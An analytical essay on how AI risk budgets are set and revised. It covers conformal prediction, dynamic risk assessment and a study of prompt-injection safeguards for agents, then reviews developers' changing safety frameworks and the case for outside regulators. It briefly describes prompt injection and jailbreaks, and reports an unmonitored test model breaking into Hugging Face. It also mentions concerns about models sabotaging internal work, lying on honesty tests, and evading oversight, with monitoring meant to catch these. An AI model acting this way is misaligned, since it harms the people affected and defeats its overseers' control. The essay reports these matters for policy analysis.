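Conformal prediction turns a model's single guess into a range that should contain the true answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. It sets the width of the range by looking at how far off earlier guesses were. This works if new cases resemble old ones, but the range can become too narrow when conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting it after every case:

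a(t+1) = a(t) + g(a − err(t))

- a is the target miss rate, the share of cases in which the range may fail to contain the truth. It never changes.
- t is the number of the case, counting from 1.
- a(t) is the working miss rate for case t. The software chooses a range that would have missed in that share of earlier cases, so a lower a(t) gives a wider range.
- err(t) is 1 if the range misses in case t, and 0 if it contains the truth.
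- g is the step size, which controls how strongly the rule reacts.

With a = 0.1 and g = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. The rate therefore holds steady when there are nine hits for every miss.

| Case | Working rate, a(t) | Result | Next working rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Hit | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.101 | Hit | 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.102 | Miss | 0.093 |
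| 4 | 0.093 | Miss | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.084 | Hit | 0.085 |

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of how much the prices of 12 stocks would fluctuate, with a target of 90% coverage. The rule performed well on all 12, but a version that held the working rate constant failed clearly on some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

They also proved that, whatever the data look like, the share of misses over the first T cases differs from a by no more than (max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (gT). In this example the limit is 91/T, so the miss rate must be within 9.1 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 cases and within 0.91 points after 10,000. The proof relies on a(t) never going far below zero or far above one. If it falls below zero, the range includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so a(t) rises again. If it goes above one, the range is empty and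 always misses, so a(t) falls. The share of misses must therefore approach a in the long run.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a "weaker" guarantee than other conformal methods offer, because it concerns only the average over a stream of cases. That average can hide a long run of misses. If the range contains the truth 900 times in a row, the working rate climbs from 0.1 to 1 and the range shrinks. If conditions then change abruptly, there could be 112 misses in a row before the range becomes wide enough to include everything. The overall miss rate would still be 11%, close to the target. The rule becomes less cautious after a run without misses, much as NASA's managers were reassured by each shuttle that returned safely.

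The rule also tightens only after something has gone wrong. This is fine for a forecast of share prices, where one miss does little harm and helps correct later forecasts. Suppose instead that the AI service with a limit of 1 serious harm in 100 million uses applied the same rule to its filter, again with g = 0.01. A single serious harm would push the working rate below zero, and the filter would then refuse every request, just as the forecast would give a range that includes everything. Each harmless case would raise the rate by only one ten-billionth, so the service would have to refuse the next 100 million requests, a full year's use. A much smaller g would keep the service open, but the filter would barely react to the harm, and neither setting would have prevented that first harm.

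Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, object that methods like this "bound only long-run averages", and propose one for language models that is meant to give a stronger guarantee. The system acts only when a score passes a threshold that the evidence so far supports. The method guarantees that, at every round at once, the failure rate among the cases where the system acts stays below the target plus a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate. That would rule out a long run of failures late in the system's life, but the margin is widest at the start, when the operator knows least.

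The risk budget is the tolerated miss rate, a, which the person who runs the software chooses. The value a(t) is only a setting, like the position of a thermostat's valve, so changing it does not reset the budget.

### Reassessing risk while a machine is in use

Safety engineers often design a machine for the worst conditions it might meet, which makes it slower or more cautious than it needs to be the rest of the time. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cars, farm machinery and other software-controlled machines adjust to current conditions. While the machine runs, its software repeatedly estimates how dangerous the situation is, using information such as the weather, the layout of the road and what other drivers are doing. It also estimates how well the machine could cope, given worn parts or unreliable sensors. The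 software then changes settings that engineers would otherwise fix during design, such as the distance to keep from other cars.

One example is a baler that can control the steering and speed of the tractor pulling it, even though another company made the tractor. The baler's manufacturer cannot know in advance how reliable the tractor's controls will be. Each machine therefore carries a conditional certificate, which lists the safety guarantees it can give and what the other machines must provide for those guarantees to hold. When a farmer connects the machines, the software compares their certificates and can set a maximum speed to match. Experts or authorised bodies check the certificates before anyone uses the machines, so the software chooses only among variants that people have already approved.

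Schneider and colleagues do not supply the limit that this adjustment is meant to stay within. They list defining a criterion that separates safe from unsafe situations as an unsolved problem.

Aviation does have such limits, and Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, show how to check whether an aircraft still meets one after it enters service. They address practical drift, in which operators gradually loosen safeguards to improve performance and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. Practical drift resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, and they compare it to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit.

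Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and a controller keeps it near the centreline. The accident to avoid is running off the side. Among the safeguards are one that disengages the neural network when it can no longer be trusted and another that brakes in an emergency. To monitor them, Denney and Pai use safety indicators, which are measurable quantities with a threshold and a period over which to count. The calculation has four stages:

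1. In 32 test runs, the safeguard that disengages the network fails 8 times. It therefore works an estimated 75% of the time, and the indicator allows it to fail at most twice in 10 uses.
2. To get more aircraft through, the operator lets the network stay in control for longer when the aircraft strays from the centreline. The safeguard then fails, by its original definition, in 4 of 10 uses.
3. Pooling the tests with the new results gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. The same evidence raises the estimated chance that the runway markings are obscured from 5% to 6.7%.
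4. Feeding both figures into a model of how accidents happen gives a new probability of running off the runway.

Later the operator also delays the emergency braking, and the estimate rises again.

| | Approved baseline | After the first change | After both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of running off the side, per taxi operation | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 | 24 in 100,000 |
| Compared with the baseline | 1 | 1.5 times | 15 times |
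| Risk category | Low | Low | Medium |

Denney and Pai describe the final rise as about tenfold, measured from the middle column. Either way, the aircraft no longer meets its safety target, even though it may have had no accidents. At 24 in 100,000, there is a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations without running off the runway, so an operator who waited for accidents would probably notice nothing. In the first change, risk rose by half but the category stayed at "low", so an operator who looked only at categories would have missed the rise. AI developers who describe risk in broad tiers could miss a similar one.

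To prevent a disguised reset, Denney and Pai instruct operators who relax a safeguard to keep counting failures by the original definition. Under the relaxed definition, the failures would disappear from the record and the estimate would stay the same.

These invented figures illustrate how little ten observations can prove. A safeguard that still worked exactly 75% of the time would have about a 47% chance of failing at least three times in ten and so breaching the indicator. That may be tolerable if a breach leads only to an inspection, but not if it grounds the aircraft.

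The method re-estimates the risk and compares it with a baseline that regulators have approved. Denney and Pai say their work does not cover how to set and approve the target.

### A test on AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply such methods to AI agents, which call other software to carry out tasks such as sending a message or making a payment. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tests them against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The researchers recorded six leading models under attack, then replayed the recordings to see which calls different safeguards would have blocked. They set separate risk budgets for parts of a call with different roles. For the most sensitive parts, such as a credential or the target of an action, the budget was 1% in familiar conditions.

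They then froze the thresholds and applied them to eight new conditions, with attacks or models that had not been used to set the thresholds. With a separate threshold for each part of a call, no attack succeeded, but the safeguard often intervened needlessly, with an over-intervention rate of 30.6%. A single threshold for the whole call stayed within the budgets 42.5 percentage points less often. The safeguard also made the agents much less useful. In familiar conditions, their utility score was 9.9% when the system abandoned suspicious calls, compared with 27.2% under a simpler threshold that was about as safe for the most sensitive parts.

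Frozen thresholds had no formal guarantee in the new conditions, and the researchers had to recalibrate them to restore it. This is re-estimation, because it changes the thresholds to keep the budget fixed. The experiment did not update thresholds after every call, which Gibbs and Candès's rule would do, so it provides little evidence of how an agent would perform under continuous adjustment.

The poor result for the single threshold is a reason to be careful about reallocating risk. An underwater vehicle's owner loses the same vehicle wherever it crashes, so it doesn't matter which step carries the risk. But an AI system's failures can range from a badly worded subject line to a leaked password, and a rule that limits only the total risk can let serious failures increase as long as trivial ones decline.

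The researchers also made a small reset in the experiment, allowing 2% for the most sensitive parts in the new conditions instead of 1%. They may have had good reasons, but their method did not require them to double the figure.

### Rules that change the budget itself

None of these methods could determine whether the operator of the AI service should accept ten serious harms a year instead of one. The operator could use them to lower the estimate, move risk from one use to another or shut the service down, but somebody would still have to set the tolerated amount. Google's advice on loosening targets comes closest to settling that amount, but it leaves the decision to a manager.

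A rule can reset a budget without any new decision. Suppose the rule allows one serious harm for every two lives that the service's medical advice saves. If the service saves one life per 50 million uses, the budget is one harm at 100 million uses and ten at 1 billion. A fixed limit of one harm per 100 million uses would allow the same numbers. But if the service improved to saving one life per 25 million uses, the budget at 1 billion uses would double to 20 harms, while the fixed limit would still allow ten. If the service stopped saving lives, the budget would fall to zero.

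Such a rule takes benefits into account, which critics say fixed limits fail to do, and it is set before the operator is in trouble. But its author has decided that saving two people justifies seriously harming one, who may have nothing to gain from the service. No measurement can show that two is the right number. Someone independent of the operator would also have to count the lives saved.

A rule can respond only to what its author thought to measure. One that tracked uses and lives saved would not react if a new version of the model could help with a kind of attack nobody had considered. The conditional certificates for farm machinery cover only the variants their authors foresaw. Under Thurgood's policy, disputes the rule cannot settle go to the chief technology officer. AI systems change quickly and in ways that surprise their developers, so an AI company would probably have to fall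 back on human judgement more often than a website or a tractor maker does.

Writing the rule early helps because its author cannot yet know which launch it will delay. But the rule binds its author only if someone else can enforce it. Google's reliability engineers can stop a product team that has exhausted its error budget, but Google itself can change the target, the policy and the way it counts failures. An AI company that adopted an error budget for serious harms would have the same freedom, unless it needed outside permission to rewrite the rule.

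## The case for developers revising their own limits, and their record

AI developers can already rewrite their safety frameworks without outside permission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Defenders of this freedom argue that developers find out before anyone else when a limit no longer fits, though critics object that developers are also the first to benefit from loosening it.

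### What developers see first

Developers test models long before they release them, so they usually learn of a new ability before anyone else. They can also act on it within days, as OpenAI did in August 2026 with a model called Astra. On 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. It slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the threshold. Congress, by comparison, took four years to change the Delaney Clause after a court ruling put pressure on it to act.

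Outsiders see much less of the evidence than developers do. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A reader with only the published figures would struggle to say where Anthropic's thresholds should be. But that is partly because of Anthropic's redactions, and an authority with the power to demand the data would not have the same difficulty.

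Developers also learn by trying to follow their own rules. Anthropic's online update log (2026) lists four ways the company fell short of its policy in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, which was arguably a breach. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they may have understated the model's capabilities. In one area, its tests were not designed to give as much advance warning as the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, and concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its rules more flexible. Few outsiders could have compiled such a list. But critics would expect a company that examines its own breaches to decide that its rules should be more flexible.

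### Karnofsky's argument about costly triggers

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the writing of version 3.0 of the policy, has made the most detailed case for letting a developer loosen its own limits. In earlier versions, Anthropic worked out which safeguards would keep risk low at each level of capability, and committed to pausing if it could not put them in place. Karnofsky thinks this backfired. People at the company understood the next capability thresholds to require security that could keep out state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in that time without drastically slowing development or pausing it, perhaps for years.

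Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have had very burdensome consequences for Anthropic, so the company had a strong reason to conclude that its models had not reached one. That could mislead everyone else about the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as one of Anthropic's two main justifications for the rewrite.

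Suppose a company would lose $500 million in delayed sales if it admitted crossing one of its own limits. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, which would cost it $1 billion in penalties and lost trust. The expected cost of keeping quiet is $200 million, so a company that cared only about money would keep quiet. If admitting it cost only $50 million, the same company would admit it.

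The same figures support a different remedy, which is to raise the chance of discovery. If admission still costs $500 million but the chance of discovery rises to 60%, silence has an expected cost of $600 million, so the company does better by admitting. Independent testers with good access could raise that chance without weakening any safeguard.

A trigger that requires little of the operator also protects people less. In the example of the AI service, a more capable version would cause ten serious harms a year. Requiring the operator to add a filter once the threshold is crossed would prevent nine of them. Requiring only a published report would prevent none, though it would give the public a more honest account of the harms.

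Karnofsky would instead set targets that are ambitious but achievable. His best example is protection against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He believes the policy pushed Anthropic to build stronger protection against jailbreaks in requests about chemical and biological weapons than it would otherwise have built. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a reason to cooperate. He is less sure that the work deserved so much effort. By contrast, he says the security goals could be read in two ways, one too easy and the other unachievable.

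This is good evidence that public targets can change a company's behavior. It is weaker evidence about where a limit should be, because a target chosen for being achievable reflects what the developer can do, not how much harm the public should bear.

Karnofsky also argues that nobody yet knows enough to write rigid commitments that will still look wise in a few years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that anyone who would rather not be bound could make the same argument.

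### Who signs a change

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Consultation does not give the Trust a veto, though Anthropic does need its approval for the choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic must publish the new version and a list of the differences by the day the version takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

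The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model, although the board and the Trust must approve the report too if the case relies heavily on what competitors are doing. The officer decides how to interpret the policy. The people a limit would stop are therefore the ones who propose changing it, which is the concern behind the precommitment argument, and the board is the main check on them.

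Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Proposed changes to the framework follow the same process. Google DeepMind's framework has internal governance bodies approve the company's response when a model nears a threshold, but that decision concerns the individual model, not where the threshold should be. None of these three kinds of decision requires approval from outside the company.

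### Anthropic's nine versions

The board approved every revision in the table below. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is the set of safeguards Anthropic introduced for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

| Version and date | Main changes | Direction | Anthropic's reason | Model release nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First policy, with a commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |
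| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; a model's ability to survive and copy itself prompts more tests instead of stronger safeguards; new threshold for AI research | Mixed | Frequent deadlines left too little time to improve the tests | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Capabilities do not fall into neat levels | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five weeks earlier |
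| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affect the risk | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more commitment to pause; new Risk Reports and safety Roadmap | Looser on safeguards, tighter on reporting | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month |
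| 3.1, early April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI-research threshold | Redefined | Readers had found the wording ambiguous | Claude Mythos Preview, the same month |
| 3.2, late April 2026 | Trust can ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None given | Claude Mythos Preview, the same month |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Redefined | To match the threat more closely | Claude Fable 5, two weeks later |
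| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower AI-research threshold; full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed | The threshold should detect AI progress that feeds on itself; some information is too sensitive to share widely | Claude Fable 5, a month earlier |

Five of the eight revisions loosened at least one rule. Only version 3.2 purely tightened the rules. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 changed definitions in ways that are hard to classify as looser or stricter.

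The longer testing interval is the easiest change to judge, because Anthropic published its reason and admitted that it had missed a three-month deadline by three days. It then doubled the interval to six months. Its explanation is plausible, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability, but a company that needed a few more days could have chosen four months. The longer interval also gives a model more time to improve unnoticed, though a large enough jump in the computing power and methods behind a model triggers new tests sooner.

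The narrower security standard of May 2025 is harder to assess. The previous version excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, while the new one excluded every sophisticated insider and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic gave two arguments for the change. For weapons, it worried mainly about large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to allow than a theft. For automated AI research, it worried about the model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft.

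These are arguments that the risk is lower than the old rule implied, so Anthropic presented the change as a re-estimate. Yet it made the change eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic had little reason to narrow the older standard if it already met it. Otherwise, it would have had to delay the model, break its policy or change the policy. Outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot check how many employees could have stolen the model or what safeguards they would have had to get past.

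### The dropped pause commitment

Anthropic made its largest change to its policy in version 3.0. It had earlier described the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risk "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund note that this implied a pause whenever the company could not meet that standard, although an escape clause tied to competitors' conduct had always weakened the promise. Version 3.0 drops that promise. Anthropic now guarantees only the measures it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, and recommends stronger ones to the whole industry. Those recommendations now include security good enough to stop a government's hackers from stealing a model.

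Anthropic made little effort to hide that this was a reset. It argued that the earlier promise was unwise for one company acting alone, not that the risk was smaller than it had believed.

In return, the company promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also publishes a Roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It had completed two of these goals by April 2026. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished another goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks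 and comparing it with the work of outside participants in its bug bounty programme. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable targets produce work, although starting a research project is much easier than securing a model.

Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about version 3.0 but became more favourable. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused when required, which Anthropic believed would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

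They still have several reservations. They think that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that carries unacceptable risk. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that admitting to high risk in a report would have the same effect. Other developers may copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could have bound itself more tightly without giving up much, for instance by requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability.

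Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is harsher about the broken promise. He argues that people relied on it when deciding whether to support Anthropic or work there. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told Habryka more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In an earlier online exchange, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic dismissed a critic who doubted that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now offers "no commitments, only statements of intent".

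The replies are partly about what earlier statements meant. The policy always allowed for amendments. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core aim, and he wishes the first version had not given such a strong impression of one. Mowshowitz accepts that Karnofsky had been consistent and notes that even the critics do not think Anthropic should pause merely because it once promised to. He also thanks the company for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the rule later. But he objects that Anthropic gained trust from a stronger promise than the one it now says it made.

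Karnofsky's defence does not fully answer that objection. A limit that a developer can amend may be useful inside the company, since staff still have to explain each departure from it. Outsiders can rely on the limit only if they know how easily it can change, and some Anthropic employees described the company's limit as though it could not be changed.

### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks less often.

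| Developer and date | Main changes | Direction | Stated reason | Model release nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | First framework, covering hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No longer tracks persuasion; adds AI self-improvement | Mixed | Other company rules deal with persuasion | o3 and o4-mini, a day later |
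| OpenAI, August 2026 | Announces a rewrite; requires closer monitoring of training | Tighter in practice | The old framework no longer fits the models | Astra, then in testing |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | First framework | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommends security levels for each threshold; adds a plan for models that deceive | Mostly tighter | Lessons from the first year | Gemini 2.0, a day later |
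| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation; extends safety reviews to some internal uses | Mostly tighter | New evidence and research | None |

Two developments in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI to start again on its safety rules: Astra's hacking ability, and a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, by a different unreleased model that OpenAI was testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do.

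On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting a framework that mostly dated from 2023. It had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new kind of monitoring whenever it used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its most capable models. The software examines the model's internal activity at every step of its output and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

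This episode is the best evidence for letting developers revise their own limits. Within a few weeks, and before it had finished writing the new rules, OpenAI found a gap in its existing ones, imposed an expensive safeguard and accepted a delay. But it had also recently been embarrassed in public, so the episode is weaker evidence of how a developer acts without public scrutiny.

There was a dispute at the time over whether the team in charge of the framework still existed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had, a month earlier, disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

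In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. No outsider ordered the decision, which delayed OpenAI in a competitive market. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

OpenAI's new framework took longer than its new safeguards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wanted written safety arguments before any advanced training run could continue, but it was still working on a framework to codify this. The April 2025 text was therefore still the formal standard, with stricter practices on top of it. OpenAI described its safeguards more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. Practices that go beyond the written rules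 are welcome, but a developer can withdraw them without amending those rules.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's revisions, unlike Anthropic's, have mostly added thresholds and duties. One of them casts doubt on the idea that developers simply follow the evidence. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. The two companies had access to similar research and comparable models. They may have disagreed about the facts, or only about which internal policy should cover the problem, but at least one of them relied on judgement and not on the evidence alone.

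Meta published its framework in February 2025 and promised to stop developing any model whose risk it judged critical and could not reduce. It defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so they can shift when other tools become available. xAI published a draft the same month and a finished version in August, six weeks after it had released Grok 4. Unlike most frameworks, the finished version included a numerical limit. xAI would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on a particular honesty test. This limit is lenient, but the public will be able to see the size of any change xAI makes to it.

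### Corrections and concessions

According to the precommitment argument, requests to loosen a limit come when the limit is about to stop something. Anthropic has revised its policy often enough, and explained the changes fully enough, to allow a rough test of this claim.

Anthropic relaxed several of its commitments around the time they would have constrained it. It lengthened the testing interval just after missing a deadline. It dropped its promise to define the next level's tests less than two months before releasing the first model that would have required them, and it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before that release. Version 3.0 of its policy removed a lower threshold for automated AI research, which a model would have met by doing all the work of a junior researcher. Two weeks earlier, the company had acknowledged that it was finding it harder to rule out that its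 models had met this threshold. Anthropic narrowed the remaining research threshold in July 2026, when its models were close to meeting it.

A rule change close to a release proves little by itself, because a company that releases a model every eight weeks is within two weeks of a release half the time. It is more telling that each rule changed just before or just after it mattered.

The developers' own account predicts the same pattern, because people find the flaws in a rule when they try to apply it. Honest corrections would also cluster around the time a rule starts to constrain developers, so the timing of a revision can't show whether they made it because of something they learned or out of self-interest.

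The direction of the changes is slightly more informative. A developer that was only correcting mistakes should find some rules too lax and others too strict. Anthropic added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, but most of the tighter rules that remain in version 3.4 require the company to report, disclose or seek review, while several of the rules it relaxed could have delayed a model. This favours the critics but doesn't settle the question, because a company might deliberately start with strict rules and relax them as it learns.

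It would help more if Anthropic published its risk estimate and the amount of risk it tolerated before and after each change, because readers could then tell whether it had corrected its estimate or accepted more risk (a reset). Its changelog gives no such figures. Readers could identify version 3.0 as a reset because the company more or less announced it, but they have to take the reason for the ASL-3 change on trust.

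Outside review has helped a little. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the first report under version 3.0 did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had shared private material with METR, which published its disagreement anyway. But METR could only comment, and Anthropic remained free to proceed.

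In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that developers will move or find a way to ignore a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and that they will act on an obviously dangerous model even if it has not technically crossed one. He would still prefer them to honour a threshold when they think a crossing should not count, since otherwise it does not commit them to anything.

### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November 2026

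Anthropic's automated-research threshold is the closest thing to a test of Karnofsky's argument. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In the company's example, computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient in a baseline year, so the effective scale of its models grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means achieving two such years of growth, or 81-fold, in one year.

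The July revision settled a case that Anthropic's staff had debated. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold growth a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, since two years of threefold growth also give ninefold growth, but progress is no faster than before. Under version 3.4 this does not count, because the pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

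Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect self-reinforcing AI progress, and that a constant pace is poor evidence of it. It disclosed the change in the policy's changelog and again in its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

The revision took effect on 8 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had a week later posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR took figures in the private version of the Risk Report to imply that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

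If Anthropic had narrowed the threshold to avoid crossing it, the attempt soon failed. In late October, in documents for its planned share sale, the company warned investors that it might not notice a large acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), that it might rewrite the policy. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. As of 12 November, the company's policy page showed no version later than 3.4, and Zinner found no announcement of the crossing there or in the company's newsroom.

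A week later the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary. At this threshold, version 3.4 requires Anthropic to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including misconduct by its own staff. Anthropic must also assess its models' behaviour systematically, improve its search for jailbreaks and report on all this, with outside review. None of these measures stops it from training or releasing a model, although separate clauses can require a delay in certain circumstances involving competitors.

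This is what we would expect if Karnofsky's argument is right. Once crossing the threshold no longer meant an extremely expensive security programme or a pause, Anthropic declared it crossed based on forecasts, without waiting for proof. But Anthropic also had another incentive to disclose, because a company that sells shares can face lawsuits if it hides an important risk from investors. That makes silence riskier, as better outside testing would, so the episode cannot show that Anthropic declared the crossing because the consequences were less demanding.

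The wording of version 3.4 also has a gap. It requires outside review of a heavily redacted report once a *model* crosses the threshold. Anthropic determined that the threshold had been met, but not that any existing model had met it, so the company itself has to decide whether the requirement now applies.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for a long time at real cost. After only a few days, it is too early to tell whether this pause meets that condition. The announcement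 also concerned public releases, whereas the automated-research threshold largely concerns Anthropic's internal use of its models.

A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. In version 3.4, Anthropic suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave the matter to the companies. Both argue for letting developers revise their own limits only until somebody else has the knowledge and power to do it.

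## The case for outside authorities, and the powers AI law gives them

People who want an outside authority, such as a regulator, legislature or court, to control risk budgets argue that understanding a risk does not give anyone the right to impose it on other people. They can hold this view without believing that the authority would understand AI better than a developer does.

### Who pays for the harm

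A developer collects the revenue from its system, while much of the harm may fall on people who have never dealt with the company. Economists call such harm an externality. Suppose the AI service has grown to 1 billion uses a year, and each year it earns its operator $10 million and causes ten serious harms to bystanders, which a court would value at $5 million each. A filter that costs $4 million a year would prevent nine of them, or $45 million of harm. But if only one victim in twenty can trace the harm to the service and win compensation, the filter saves the operator $2.25 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

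Better liability law could fix this case without anyone setting a risk budget, since the filter pays for itself once victims recover about 9% of their losses. Liability works less well against catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If an operator with $100 million in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year, but the operator's own expected loss is at most $100,000. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a hundredth of what the danger justifies. A regulator can require the operator to spend the full amount before any damage occurs.

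Regulators have skewed incentives too. An official who approves a dangerous system may lose a career, but few people will blame an official for the lives that a blocked medical service would have saved. So a regulator may set the budget too low where a developer would set it too high. Defenders of regulators could reply that voters and courts can correct an overcautious regulator, whereas bystanders have no say in a company's decisions.

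### Deciding how safe is safe enough

A developer's technical expertise gives it no special claim to decide how much harm other people should accept, because that is a value judgement.

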